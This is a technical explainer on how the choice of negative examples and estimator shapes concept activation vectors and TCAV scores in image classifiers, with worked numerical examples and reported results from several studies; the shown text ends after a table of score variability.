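# How the choice of negative examples shapes concept activation vectors

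## What a concept activation vector is and why it needs negatives

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that corresponds to something a person can name, such as stripes, the colour red, or a ruler next to a skin lesion. Researchers use CAVs to test whether a trained network's output depends on the named thing. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a procedure called Testing with CAVs (TCAV), which summarises the answer as a number between 0 and 1.

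The TCAV paper's running example is an image classifier that recognises zebras, and the question is whether stripes are important to the class zebra. Saliency maps, a common tool for explaining such classifiers, mark the pixels that mattered most in one photograph. A bright patch on the zebra's flank does not show whether the network responded to the stripes, the animal's outline or the black and white colouring, and it applies only to that photograph. TCAV tests a concept that the user picks, such as stripes, across the whole class.

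### From activations to a direction

An image classifier computes its answer in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer gives one output per class. The numbers that one layer computes for an input are that input's activations at that layer. Written as a list, they form a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers. For example, a layer with a 14-by-14 grid of positions and 512 channels per position yields a vector of 100,352 numbers.

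Using a CAV assumes that some weighted combination of those numbers represents stripes, even though usually no single number does. Striped images would then lie further along a certain direction than other images.

To find the direction, an analyst collects a positive set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set, which is whatever the analyst chooses to separate them from. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the open-source software library Captum, uses 120 images of striped textures as positives and 120 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, as negatives. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier learns one weight per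 activation and a threshold, and it labels an image "striped" when the weighted sum of the activations exceeds the threshold. The points exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary through the space of activations. The CAV is the vector at right angles to that boundary (its normal), pointing to the side where the positives lie.

None of this alters the network. Stripes need not be one of its classes, and the striped pictures need not come from its training data. The classifier doesn't have to separate the examples perfectly either. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual accuracy of these classifiers as 80 to 95%. Analysts commonly treat high accuracy as evidence that the layer encodes the concept. They use a separate measure, sensitivity, to test whether the network uses the concept to recognise zebras.

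A concept activation vector needs negatives to separate the effect of stripes from everything the striped images share with pictures in general. Averaging the activations of the striped images alone would mix the two. In many networks, activations are never negative, so the averages of almost any two sets of photographs point in roughly the same direction, and stripes account for only a small deviation from a large common component. Isolating that deviation requires a comparison with other images. The analyst's choice of negatives therefore helps determine the orientation of the boundary between the two sets.

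### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Take one zebra photograph and push its activations a tiny distance along the CAV. If the network's zebra output rises, the photograph has positive sensitivity to stripes; if it falls, negative. Sensitivity is the rate of that change. For a CAV v of length 1 it equals a dot product:

sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra output) · v

The gradient lists how fast the zebra output changes as each activation grows. This output is the class's raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities. *Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on the method, explains that sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is under 90 degrees, and negative when it is larger.

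Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards stripes makes this image more zebra-like to the network. With the same network and positives, a different negative set might have produced the CAV (0.28, 0.96), which is about 21 degrees from the first. The sensitivity for the same photograph would then be 2 × 0.28 − 1 × 0.96 = −0.4, so a step towards stripes would make the image less zebra-like to the network.

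The TCAV score summarises the whole class. It is the share of the class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive. Suppose that ten zebra photographs have these sensitivities under the original CAV:

0.4, −1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 1.3, 0.2, −0.3, 0.6, 0.05, 0.7

Eight of the ten are positive, so the TCAV score is 8/10 = 0.8. This means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra output for 80% of the zebra photographs, not that stripes account for 80% of the decision. The score uses only the sign of each value, so the image at 0.05 contributes as much as the image at 1.3. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that keeps the magnitudes, but the sign count became the standard.

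Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the conventional reading of the scale. A score close to 1 means that the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a low score means that it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. However, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that an input with zero sensitivity counts the same as one with negative sensitivity. A network whose zebra output did not depend on the stripes direction at all would therefore score 0, as would a network in which stripes always lowered the zebra output.

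### What the original method specifies about negatives

Kim and colleagues describe producing a CAV by training a classifier on examples of a concept and "random counterexamples". They devote a subsection to choosing the positive examples. The user can pick examples that represent the concept or find an independent data set already labeled with it, and 30 pictures from an image search engine were enough for some of their tests. For negatives in the basic method, they offer only a parenthetical example, "e.g., a set of random photos". They give fuller instructions only for the relative CAV, whose negatives are examples of other concepts. Their zebra result uses a relative CAV that compares stripes with other textures.

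The formal definition also differs slightly from practice. It describes a boundary between examples with the concept and "examples without a concept", but the second group is actually random, and nothing in the procedure checks that a random photo has no stripes. Later accounts handle this differently. Li asks for random images without stripes, a condition that Kim and colleagues do not state. The Captum tutorial samples uniformly from ImageNet, with an instruction to keep the random images distinct from the concept images and from the zebra photographs used in the test. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a review co-written by TCAV's first author, defines the CAV from a set P of positive examples and a set N of negative ones, but does not specify where N comes from.

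Kim and colleagues also didn't say which negatives they used in the experiment that first supported the method. They built a data set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy held up, it had been relying on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores closely tracked this approximate ground truth for cabs and cucumbers. This is a good test of whether TCAV can recover what a network uses. But they described only how they made the positives (the class's images for the picture concept, captions among shuffled pixels for the caption concept), so the experiment cannot show how far the result depended on the negatives.

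An analyst who deliberately chooses negatives has four options. Random examples are the default, though researchers sample them in different ways. Wenkmann and Garreau draw them uniformly from the network's training set, and prefer them to contrary concepts because they are easier to get. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) draws its random sets from the rest of the pool that supplied the concept set, so the negatives are also skin images.

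If a data set has expert labels, the analyst can instead use images labelled as lacking the concept. Nicolson and colleagues did this for a melanoma classifier, using skin images that experts had marked "absent" for a given feature. The negatives can also be examples of a different concept, as in a relative CAV. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based saliency maps, builds each concept's CAV using image regions from the other concepts as negatives.

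The last option is to name no negatives and let an algorithm find the concepts. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Li describes as an automated version of TCAV, cuts a class's images into segments and clusters them, and each cluster becomes a candidate concept. The user doesn't have to collect examples, but ACE still uses sets of random images as negatives when it computes the CAVs for a cluster's TCAV score.

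### Variation within a pool and change of pool

People who complain that CAVs are unstable often conflate variation between samples from one pool of negatives with variation between pools. Suppose an analyst draws 120 ImageNet photographs as negatives and computes a score for stripes and zebra. If she draws another 120 from ImageNet and gets a somewhat different score, only the sample has changed, but if she draws from a collection of fabric close-ups instead, she has changed the pool. Sampling more ImageNet photographs would give her a more precise estimate of the score for that pool, but it wouldn't show her what score the fabric pool would give.

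The Captum tutorial gives a small example of how results vary when the negatives are drawn from the same pool. It trains the stripes CAV once against each of two random sets from ImageNet, and scores 50 zebra photographs at three layers. All the TCAV scores are 0.98 or 1.0, so they differ by at most one photograph. The tutorial also reports a magnitude, which reflects the size of the sensitivities, and at one layer this is 2.20 with one random set and 1.08 with the other. Two draws are far too few to estimate the spread, but they show that the TCAV score can stay nearly the same when the CAV changes.

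To measure this variation, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number N of random examples from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each value, each on a separate sample from a fixed pool. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N, which matches what they had proved under mild conditions. Ten times as many random examples therefore gave about a tenth of the variance. The variance of a single input's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

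In many of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score dropped at first and then levelled off, however many random examples they added. They trace this to borderline inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of the sensitivity and so change whether the input counts towards the score. They warn that an analyst might get 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next, and draw opposite conclusions. Schnoor and colleagues add that the problem is worst for concepts with a weak or neutral influence, because many inputs then have a sensitivity near zero. It hardly arises for stripes and zebra, where the scores are 0.98 or higher.

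As N grows, the CAV converges to a limit that depends partly on the pool, so drawing more examples from the same pool doesn't show how the CAV would change with a different one. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of the pool and the number of examples exactly for one simple kind of CAV, the difference of means. The pool's average activations determine where the CAV is centred, while the number of examples affects only the scatter around that centre. They call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it.

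The original method guards against results that depend on one particular batch of random negatives. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores pass a significance test. If every batch comes from ImageNet, consistent scores establish that the result is stable for ImageNet negatives, but negatives from another pool could still give a different result.

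In their melanoma study, Nicolson and colleagues kept the same positives but replaced random negatives with images labelled "absent". The TCAV scores looked much the same, but the pattern of similarities between the CAVs changed. With the "absent" images, the CAVs for some concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were most similar to each other. They suspect that the shared negatives caused this.

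## How the negative set changes the direction

How far a new negative set moves the CAV depends on the estimator, the procedure that turns the two sets of activations into one vector. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier. Other researchers subtract one set's average activation from the other's, which is the easiest estimator to calculate by hand.

### Subtracting one mean from the other

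Let m+ be the mean activation vector of the positive set and m− the mean of the negative set. The difference of means is

v = m+ − m−

Schnoor and colleagues call this PatternCAV. The direction v includes every property in which the striped images and the negatives differ on average, whether or not the analyst had it in mind. If the striped images are also brighter than the negatives, v points partly towards brightness. A property that both sets have to the same degree cancels out, even if it is obvious in every picture.

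In this invented example, a layer has only three activations, which measure how striped an image is, how close-up it is, and how clearly it shows an animal. The positive examples are striped fabric swatches, with mean activations (3, 4, 0). The negative examples can be either random photographs, with mean (1, 0, 1), or swatches of other textures, with mean (0, 4, 0). The gradient of the zebra output is (1, −1, 2) for every input, so the output rises with stripes and with animals, and falls as the framing gets closer.

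With the photographs as negatives, v = (2, 4, −1). The largest component is close-up, because the swatches differ from ordinary photographs more in framing than in stripes. The sensitivity is 2 − 4 − 2 = −4 for every zebra image, so the TCAV score is 0. With the other textures as negatives, the framing cancels and v = (3, 0, 0), which has only a stripes component. The sensitivity is 3 and the score is 1. An analyst who used only the photographs would conclude that stripes lower the zebra output, although they raise it.

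The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two CAVs it is about 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees.

### When the sign flips

Writing g for the gradient and multiplying out the dot product gives

sensitivity = g · v = g · m+ − g · m−

The sensitivity is positive when g · m+ exceeds g · m−. With the difference of means and a constant gradient, changing the negative set therefore flips the sign exactly when g · m+ lies between the old and new values of g · m−. In the example, g · m+ is −1, while g · m− is 3 for the photographs and −4 for the textures.

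If the gradient is the same everywhere, g · m is the network's average zebra output for a set of images, plus a constant that is the same for all sets. The sensitivity is then the difference between the average zebra output for the positives and that for the negatives. The photographs have a higher average output than the striped swatches because some photographs show animals and few are close-ups.

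The cosine between two CAVs is a poor predictor of whether the sign will flip, as a third negative set shows. Suppose the analyst uses extreme close-ups of faintly striped material as negatives, with mean (2, 6, 0).

| Negative set | m− | v | g · m− | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 4, −1) | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Other textures | (0, 4, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | −4 | 3 | 1 |
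| Extreme close-ups | (2, 6, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | −4 | 3 | 1 |

The CAV for the extreme close-ups has a cosine of about 0.45 with the CAV for the other textures, almost the same as the cosine between the photograph and texture CAVs. But here the sensitivity doesn't change, because moving the negatives' mean at right angles to the gradient turns the CAV without affecting g · v. Scaling each CAV to length 1, as analysts usually do, would change the sizes of the sensitivities in the table but not their signs.

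### FastCAV gives the same direction

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compute CAVs without training a classifier. The method takes the mean activation of the positive examples, subtracts the mean activation of all positive and negative examples together, and scales the result to length 1. The paper reports that this is 46 times faster on average than training a classifier.

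The negatives appear only in the overall mean, so FastCAV may seem less dependent on them than the difference of means. In fact the two are parallel. With n positives and N negatives, the overall mean is (n m+ + N m−)/(n + N), and so

m+ − overall mean = N/(n + N) × (m+ − m−)

The fraction in front is positive, so scaling to length 1 removes it. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the relation for sets of equal size with Gaussian activations, where the fraction is 1/2, but the relation also holds without either condition. The three-activation example and the sign-flip rule therefore apply to FastCAV unchanged.

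### Linear discriminant analysis also uses the spread

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same difference and corrects it for how much the examples vary. Its vector is

w = S⁻¹ (m+ − m−)

where S is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how widely the activations vary inside the two sets and how far they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the vector along directions in which examples from the same set already differ a lot, and stretches it along directions in which they are nearly alike. The negatives now enter twice, through their mean and through their spread. If the spread is equal in all directions, LDA and FastCAV give the same direction.

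The correction can reverse a result. In the invented example, suppose the activations are uncorrelated and have within-set variances of 1 for stripes, 4 for close-up and 4 for animal. With the photographs as negatives, LDA changes the direction from (2, 4, −1) to (2, 1, −0.25). The sensitivity becomes 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the TCAV score goes from 0 to 1 even though the images are the same.

LDA is hard to estimate in a real layer, which may have 100,000 activations or more. With 60 positives and 60 negatives, the examples vary within their sets along at most 118 independent directions, so S has no inverse and software has to approximate one. In tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the resulting vectors often separated concept images from random ones poorly. LDA's accuracy was 0.63 on RegNetY, against 0.97 for FastCAV, and 0.72 against 0.89 on ResNet50. LDA did better than FastCAV on one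 network, ViT-B/16, with 0.89 against 0.83.

### Hinge loss weights the negatives near the boundary

According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV software by default trains a linear classifier with hinge loss, the loss used in a support vector machine (SVM). The classifier gives each example a score, w · x plus an intercept. The loss is zero for a positive example that scores at least 1 and for a negative example that scores −1 or lower. For any other example, the loss is the amount by which its score misses the threshold for its class. Training minimises these losses plus a penalty on the length of w.

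At the optimum, w equals a weighted sum of the positives minus a weighted sum of the negatives, and the weights on the two sides have the same total. The hinge-loss CAV is therefore also a difference of means, but with weighted means. Examples that are beyond the margin on the correct side have zero weight, and the others are called support vectors.

Adding a thousand photographs of empty sky to the negative set shifts m− towards sky and so changes the difference of means. It doesn't change the hinge-loss CAV if the classifier already scores those photographs below −1 and the balance between the hinge loss and the regularization penalty stays the same. Adding ten photographs of picket fences would barely move m−, but it could rotate the classifier's boundary because they lie close to the striped positives.

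This account fits a layer with few activations better than it fits a modern network. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained SVMs for 40 concepts on seven networks, each time with 50 concept images and 50 random images. Between 79% and 99.7% of the random images were support vectors, compared with 52% to 88% of the concept images. They suspect that the activations of concept images are more compact because the images share a concept. When nearly every negative is a support vector, nearly all of them affect the direction, although their weights can still differ.

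The SVM's direction therefore stays fairly close to the difference of means. The average cosine between SVM and FastCAV vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90 on the seven networks where both methods finished. But the SVM's direction depends much more than FastCAV's on which negatives are used. In the last layer of ResNet50 that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested, FastCAV vectors trained with different sets of 60 random images had an average cosine of 0.82. For SVM vectors the average was 0.19, so an SVM CAV was much more similar to a FastCAV (average cosine 0.78) than to another SVM CAV trained with different random images. Part of this variation comes from the SVM software, which uses a random training procedure. FastCAV has no such randomness, and its positive mean stays fixed while the negatives change.

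### Logistic regression as the negatives multiply

Logistic regression, another common choice, converts a score into a probability p that an example is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · x)))

Fitting the classifier means choosing the intercept a and the vector b, which serves as the CAV, to make the actual labels most probable. Without a penalty, the best fit makes the weighted mean of the positives equal to the weighted mean of the negatives. Each positive has weight 1 − p and each negative has weight p, where p is the predicted probability that the example is positive, so an example counts in proportion to how wrong the classifier is about it.

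Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when the positive set stays fixed and the number of negatives N grows without bound. Positives become ever rarer, so the intercept falls roughly like −log N and p approaches zero for every example. The weight 1 − p of each positive therefore approaches 1, and the positives' weighted mean becomes the ordinary mean m+. For a negative z, p becomes approximately exp(a) × exp(b · z). The factor exp(a) is common to all the negatives and cancels from their weighted mean. What remains is Owen's limit:

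m+ = average of z exp(b · z) over the pool / average of exp(b · z) over the pool

So b is the vector that makes the negatives' mean equal the positives' mean when each negative is weighted by exp(b · z). Statisticians call this weighting an exponential tilt.

Unlike subtracting means, unpenalised logistic regression gives large coefficients to properties that are rare in the pool. Suppose half the positives have a yes-or-no property and 10% of the pool does. The reweighting must make that 10% count as much as the other 90%, so exp(b) = 9 and the coefficient b is about 2.2. If only 1% of the pool has the property, exp(b) = 99 and b is about 4.6, while the difference of means rises only from 0.4 to 0.49.

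For a pool with Gaussian activations, mean m− and covariance S0, the tilt has a simple effect. It moves the mean to m− + S0 b and leaves the covariance alone. Setting the new mean equal to m+ gives

b = S0⁻¹ (m+ − m−)

This looks like the LDA formula, but it uses only the covariance of the negative pool. The positives needn't be Gaussian or have the same covariance as the negatives. Owen checked the formula with one positive at 1 and negatives spread according to a standard normal distribution, for which it predicts b = 1. The fitted value was 1.57 with 10 negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.0003 with 100,000, while the intercept fell from −3.2 to −12.0.

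### What the limit keeps from each set

In this limit, the direction depends on the whole distribution of the negative pool but only on the mean of the positives. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. He replaced all 608 active compounds with a single point at their mean and refitted the regression. Apart from the intercept, the coefficients barely changed, and the scores from the two fits had a correlation of 0.9999.

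This matters when the positive examples vary. If half the striped images are fabrics and half are road crossings, the limiting CAV is the one for their average, which may resemble neither. Owen suggests fitting a separate regression to each cluster in such cases, and either shrinking outliers towards the mean or removing them.

Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, explain that the limiting b is the best possible classifier for separating the pool from a particular distribution. Among all distributions with mean m+, this is the one closest to the pool in relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart. In CAV terms, b separates the random photographs from a hypothetical set of images that has the same average activations as the striped ones but otherwise resembles the random photographs as closely as possible. Glasserman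 and Li prove that a broad family of loss functions shares this limit with logistic regression. Exponential losses, such as the one behind AdaBoost, have different limits.

Real pools are mixtures of dogs, landscapes, fabrics and much else. Owen extends the Gaussian formula to mixtures, where the tilt shifts each cluster and also changes the clusters' relative weights. For example, if 1% of the pool is texture close-ups with b · z = 5 and everything else has b · z = 0, each close-up has a weight of exp(5), or about 148, and the close-ups supply 60% of the total weight. A logistic CAV trained against general photographs can therefore depend heavily on the few negatives that resemble the concept, so adding or removing a small group of images can matter more than the group's size suggests.

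Extra negatives from the same pool reduce noise but can't correct a misleading direction. In the three-activation example, a million photographs would give a very precise estimate of (2, 4, −1), and the TCAV score would still be 0. Extra negatives also don't make up for a small positive set. Owen points out that m+ is an average of only n examples, and its uncertainty passes directly into b.

### When there is no useful limit

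Owen's result holds under two conditions, and he gives an example of each one failing. The first is that the pool must surround m+, meaning that in every direction from m+, some fixed share of the pool must lie at least some fixed distance further out. In his example of this failing, he drew negatives from between 0 and 1 and used two positives, 0.5 and 2, whose mean is 1.25. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot average 1.25 however they are weighted, and the coefficient kept growing, from 2.9 with 10 negatives to 9.5 with 100,000. The second condition is that extreme values must be rare enough in the pool. When he drew negatives from the Cauchy distribution, which often produces enormous values, the coefficient shrank towards zero.

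Wenkmann and Garreau, who apply this theory to CAVs, say that both conditions generally hold in practice. Network activations are typically bounded, which satisfies the condition on extreme values. The evidence for the surrounding condition is weaker, because their illustration plots a small tabular model's activations in only two dimensions. A point can have neighbours on all sides in a two-dimensional projection and still lie outside the data in the full space.

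There are two good reasons to expect that negatives in image networks may not surround m+. First, a layer with 100,352 activations needs more than 100,352 negatives to surround any point, because that many points or fewer always lie in a flat slice of the space. Second, many layers output only zero or positive numbers. If an activation is zero for every striped image but positive for some random photographs, m+ lies on the edge of the pool, so the pool doesn't surround it. Owen describes the same problem for a yes-or-no predictor that is never "yes" among the positives.

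Practical CAV software avoids infinite coefficients by adding a penalty on the length of b. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the corresponding limit for a penalty of (λ/2)|b|², added once to the total loss. The tilted mean of the negatives then stops short of m+:

m+ − tilted mean of the negatives = (λ/n) b

For a Gaussian pool, substituting the tilted mean m− + S0 b gives

b = (S0 + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ (m+ − m−)

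where I is the identity matrix. The penalty has the effect of adding λ/n to the pool's variance in every direction. If λ/n is far larger than the actual variances, b is almost parallel to the difference of means. If it is far smaller, b is close to Owen's unpenalised vector. With λ = 1 and 50 positives, λ/n is 0.02, so directions in which the pool's variance is well below 0.02 behave as in the difference of means, and those well above it are divided by their variance. A setting that few analysts report therefore helps determine how the negatives enter the CAV.

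Hinge loss works poorly with very many negatives. The usual software minimises the average loss per example, and as negatives are added, a fixed number of positives makes up a shrinking share of that average. In the limit that Wenkmann and Garreau give, the objective contains only the negatives. A classifier can then reach zero loss by setting w to zero and the intercept to −1, which labels everything negative and leaves no direction. Their equation for the limiting vector omits the intercept. Without an intercept, the limit does have a direction, but it depends only on the negatives, so stripes and polka dots would have the same CAV. Equal-sized sets, which Kim and colleagues used, avoid the problem. Schnoor and colleagues add that accuracy is misleading under extreme imbalance, since a classifier that labels everything negative is almost always right.

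### Where real networks depart from the example

The three-activation example assumed one gradient for all inputs, which is exactly true in some layers. ResNet50 averages the activations of its last convolutional block over positions in the image and multiplies the averages by fixed class weights, so the zebra output has the same gradient for every photograph. The TCAV score at that layer can therefore only be 0 or 1, and the sign-flip rule holds as stated for the difference of means.

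In earlier layers each photograph has its own gradient, so the rule applies to one photograph at a time. A photograph's sensitivity changes sign if its g · m+ lies between its two values of g · m−, one for each negative set. If three photographs in ten flip from positive to negative, a score of 0.8 drops to 0.5. If two in ten flip each way, the score stays at 0.8, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the negatives had no effect. In these layers g · m also can't be read as an average zebra output, because a gradient measured at a zebra photograph may not predict the network's response to a fabric swatch.

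The rule is also less simple for the other estimators. In LDA, a new negative set changes S as well as m−, and with hinge loss or logistic regression, it changes the weights on the examples in both sets. Both terms of the comparison can then change at once, so g · m+ is no longer a fixed value to compare the negatives with.

Real activations aren't labelled stripes, close-up and animal, and a single activation often responds to several properties. In the example, a reader can see the 4 in (2, 4, −1) and suspect the framing. The same unwanted component is just as influential in a vector of 100,352 numbers, but much harder to notice.

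The available comparisons suggest that the choice of estimator often makes only a modest difference in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau found very similar CAVs across methods. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the class ladybug on the network GoogLeNet with FastCAV and with SVMs, and both ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags. When they used ACE to find concepts for the class lionfish, the top concept was stripes with either estimator, scoring 0.78 with FastCAV and 0.73 with SVMs. These comparisons kept the kind of negatives the same, so they don't show how a different pool of negatives would affect the rankings.

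## Using random images as negatives

An analyst who uses random images as negatives still has to decide which pool to draw from and how many images to draw.

### Where the random images come from

For networks trained on ImageNet, the random images usually come from ImageNet itself. The Captum tutorial takes its striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures from Broden, a collection of images with labelled textures and objects, and refers users to the original TCAV code's instructions for downloading both Broden and ImageNet. Schmalwasser and colleagues also compare Broden textures with ImageNet photographs, using 60 of each. For a Cambridge master's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) drew sets of 50 images from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept separate from the training images.

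Wenkmann and Garreau drew their negatives from the network's own training set, using pools that ranged from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts. For a network that predicts income from census records, the negatives were random people from the same records.

The software can also limit how many negatives an analyst uses. Martin reports that the original TCAV code cut every set to the size of the smallest one to keep positives and negatives balanced. An analyst with 30 striped pictures and 500 random ones would have trained on only 30 of the random ones.

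### When the pool holds a different type of image

The usual setup compares textures, which often fill the whole frame, with ordinary photographs, so the mismatch from the three-activation example is built in.

Suppose that stripes shift the mean activations by a vector s, and that being a texture close-up rather than a photograph shifts them by t. The difference of means is then

v = s + t

and the sensitivity is g · s + g · t. The analyst wants only g · s. With dotted textures, whose dots shift the mean by d, the sensitivity is g · d + g · t. Mismatch therefore adds the same amount, g · t, to an input's sensitivity for every texture in the collection. The differences between textures survive, but the signs may not, and the TCAV score depends only on signs. If g · t is large and positive for most zebra photographs, then stripes, dots and zigzags will all score close to 1, even if the network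 ignores all three patterns.

Drawing new random sets from the same pool won't reveal this problem, and high classifier accuracy doesn't rule it out. In the layers just before the output, Schmalwasser and colleagues found average accuracies between 0.85 and 0.98 for separating Broden textures from ImageNet photographs. They also tested medical concepts in a network trained on chest X-rays, and the average accuracy was only 0.71 or 0.72 with three estimators. The random images in that test were presumably X-rays too, so image type couldn't help the classifier. Random negatives also give low accuracy for concepts in skin images. But the difference in accuracy between the textures and the X-ray concepts doesn't measure mismatch, because a blurred lung boundary is harder to detect than stripes, and some of the random X-rays may also have shown a blurred boundary.

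Martin describes a case that looks like mismatch. He trained an SVM to separate striped textures from random photographs, using activations from a late layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The SVM labelled only 44 of 150 zebra pictures as striped. One of the rejected pictures had clearly visible stripes, but only in the centre. Many of his positives were textures that filled the frame, so he suspected that the SVM had learned to detect stripes across the whole image rather than stripes in general. When he added that single zebra picture to the positives and retrained, the SVM labelled 136 of the 150 as striped, and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

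The jump from 44 to 136 pictures labelled striped is limited evidence about the TCAV score, because the count depends on the classifier's threshold as well as its direction, while the score depends only on the direction. The score moved by 0.07, whereas scores from Martin's SVMs in the same layer had a standard deviation of 0.28 when he changed the random negatives and the training split. In this experiment he also changed the positives, not the pool. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

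Martin also found that, in the last block of Inception v3, the dotted CAV gave the zebra class the same TCAV score as the striped CAV. A large shared t would produce this result, but the striped CAV also gave the same score when he replaced the zebra pictures with images of pure noise. The problem may therefore lie in using the sign of the sensitivity at that layer, rather than in mismatch. He proposed counting an input only if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold, such as the mean sensitivity for random CAVs plus two standard deviations.

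ACE creates another mismatch by comparing random images with segments cut out of photographs. Any effect of the cutting becomes part of t. Given the equation, analysts can remove the part of t that comes from cropping or cutting by treating the negatives the same way as the positives. They can crop random photographs to close-ups before comparing them with textures, or cut segments from random photographs before comparing them with ACE's segments. This doesn't remove other differences, such as studio lighting.

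### When the pool contains the concept

A random pool usually includes some images that show the concept. If the concept is stripes and an analyst draws 120 images uniformly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include zebras, the chance of getting at least one zebra is about 11%. Following Captum's instruction to leave out zebras avoids this, but striped shirts, tigers and deckchairs are harder to exclude because no single class label covers them all.

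Suppose that a share p of the pool looks just like the positives, with the same mean m+, and that the rest of the pool has mean m0. The pool's mean is then p m+ + (1 − p) m0, and the difference of means becomes

v = m+ − p m+ − (1 − p) m0 = (1 − p)(m+ − m0)

The CAV gets shorter but keeps the same direction. Every sensitivity shrinks by the same factor, so no sign changes and the TCAV score stays the same. Scaling the CAV to length 1 also removes the difference in length.

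When a fraction p of the random negatives contain the concept, the CAV's direction becomes noisier, because the vector is shorter but sampling error in the negatives still shifts it sideways by about the same distance. To reach the same angular precision as with uncontaminated negatives, the analyst needs about 1/(1 − p)² times as many, which is 23% more at p = 0.1 and four times as many at p = 0.5.

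One of Wenkmann and Garreau's data sets has far more contamination than any image pool is likely to have. They tested the concepts "male" and "female" in a network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, and they drew the random examples from the same census records. About two-thirds of those records are for men, so p is about 2/3 for "male" and 1/3 for "female". The "male" CAV therefore has about a third of its full length, and the "female" CAV has about two-thirds. The two CAVs point in exactly opposite directions, and once both are scaled to length 1, the "male" one should have about four times the variance. With 100 random examples, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves for the difference of means in one layer give variances of 0.29 for "male" and 0.09 for "female". This ratio of about three is close to the prediction, although other differences between the groups may contribute.

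The formula assumes that, on average, the contaminating images match the positives in every respect. A zebra photograph has stripes, like a striped fabric swatch, but it also shows an animal. Adding zebra photographs to the pool moves m− towards both stripes and animals, so the CAV loses some of its stripes component and points further away from animals. Together, these changes can lower the score for a class like zebra.

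Contamination can distort the direction found by a classifier that has to separate the two sets more than it distorts the difference of means. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first for stripes and the second for brightness. The positives are (3, 1) and (3, 3), and the negatives are (0, 1) and (0, 3). An SVM and the difference of means both find a pure stripes direction. If we add a dark striped image at (3, 0) to the negatives, its stripes activation is the same as the positives', so the SVM can separate it from them only by brightness. The SVM's maximum-margin direction becomes (2, 2), 45 degrees from the original. The difference of means becomes (2, 0.67), about 18 degrees from the original.

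If some of the random negatives are striped, a linear classifier with only two activations often cannot separate them from the concept images without errors. With 120 images and a layer of 100,000 activations, it can almost always find a combination that separates the two sets, but it does so by using incidental details of those particular images, which then enter the CAV. A stronger penalty on the length of the vector limits this effect.

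Martin ran the reverse experiment, adding 10 or 50 random images to the training positives for stripes and repeating each test 25 times with four estimators. If a share q of the positive set is random, the difference of means becomes (1 − q)(m+ − m−), which shortens it in the same way. Of the four estimators, the difference of means stayed closest to its original direction, and its scores varied least. Scores generally drifted towards 0.51, the average for random CAVs, and drifted further with 50 added images than with 10. Noise would produce this drift, since a shorter vector with the same scatter has a less reliable sign.

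### How much more random images help

Martin also measured how much the scores depend on which random images are used. He drew ten sets of 50 images from ImageNet's validation set and combined each with ten ways of splitting the data for training. This gave 100 TCAV scores for the concept "stripes" and the class "zebra" in each of two layers of Inception v3. He then repeated this with other estimators and with sets of 500 images.

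| Estimator | Random images per set | Mixed6: mean score | Mixed6: standard deviation | Mixed9: mean score | Mixed9: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SVM | 50 | 0.83 | 0.054 | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 SVMs | 50 | 0.85 | 0.021 | 0.45 | 0.166 |
| Difference of means | 50 | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.56 | 0.085 |
| Difference of means | 500 | 0.87 | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.042 |

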